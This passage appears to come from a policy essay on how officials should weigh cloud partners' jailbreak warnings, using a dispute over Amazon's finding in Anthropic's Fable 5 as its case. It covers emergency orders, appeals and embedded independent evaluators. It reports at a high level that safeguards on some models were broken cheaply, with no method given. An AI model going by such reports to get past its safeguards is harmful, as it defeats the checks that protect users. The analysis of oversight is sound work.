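CAISI is independent of Amazon and Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. When officials have already taken a position, an outside laboratory would be a useful second check. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The comparison shows that a small non-profit can run a fair test, but it reveals little about the safeguards that Amazon got past, because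 FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return.

Disclosing its interests would take a partner almost no effort, but officials already knew that Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it. They would learn more if a partner had to state who asked for the test, which other models it tried, whom else it had told, and whether it was in a dispute with the developer. Those answers would also have settled whether the government asked Amazon for feedback.

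Written reasons would show the developer what to fix. In June, Anthropic could not tell whether officials wanted a better classifier or stricter checks on the foreign companies that used Mythos. The department could have described its concern on one page and kept the prompts and any intelligence in a secret annex. Reasons are less useful, though, if outsiders cannot compare them with a known standard. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted in August that the White House has chosen not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models.

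A developer also needs a chance to reply before officials decide. Amodei did speak to several officials, and according to Nolan, Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision. But arguing by phone is a poor substitute for having 24 or 48 hours to examine the evidence and answer it in writing.

If officials thought two days was too long to leave the gap open, they could have asked for a temporary measure. For example, Anthropic might have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, as it now does with requests that the classifier flags. Programmers would have complained, but the insurer could have kept summarising claims with Fable 5.

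An emergency order should also expire, perhaps after two weeks, unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. Lutnick's order had no end date. The Log4Shell example is a good argument for a time limit, because a jailbreak becomes less dangerous as other tools gain the capabilities it unlocks.

Appeals are the hardest safeguard to build. A court can take months, but the government lifted the June order a week after an Anthropic customer sued over it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals from researchers who think a developer has underrated their jailbreak. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. The same expert could hear appeals from a developer that thinks a partner has overrated a jailbreak.

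It is less obvious who should appoint the expert. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Amazon could reasonably object to that body judging its dispute with Anthropic, as could Anthropic to a panel picked by the Commerce Department.

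Officials would depend less on partners' warnings if they found more flaws themselves. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside assessments by independent specialists. Microsoft has its own interests here, since it sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and trains its own. Testing before release would help but could still miss flaws. Amazon found a gap in Fable 5 within days of its launch, even though government testers had worked on the model beforehand.

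### Evaluators with no models to sell

Independent evaluators are another source of evidence, and they do not compete with the developers they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

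OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI has let in more organisations than Anthropic, but Anthropic seems to have given METR more freedom.

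These arrangements partly answer a criticism in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. But the evaluators still work inside a company at its invitation, and may hesitate to publish something that could lead the company to end their access.

They would also be better at answering some questions than others. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* links to a September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, who argue that embedded assessors can examine more deeply the risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Finding Amazon's jailbreak didn't require inside access, but METR staff inside Anthropic in June might have been able to establish when Amazon's warning arrived, who read it, and whether engineers had started on a repair before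 officials called. Those facts would have largely settled whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

The publishing limits matter most when time is short. Redacting the exact prompts is sensible, because attackers could use them. But a delay of even a week would have made an evaluator's report useless to the officials who met on 12 June. It is unclear whether METR or the others are allowed to brief the government before they publish. If they are, officials could call them as soon as a partner's report arrives and get an opinion the same day from people who know the developer's systems and own none of its shares.

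Evaluators cannot take over the whole of a cloud partner's role, because access to Anthropic does not let METR see the prompts on Bedrock.
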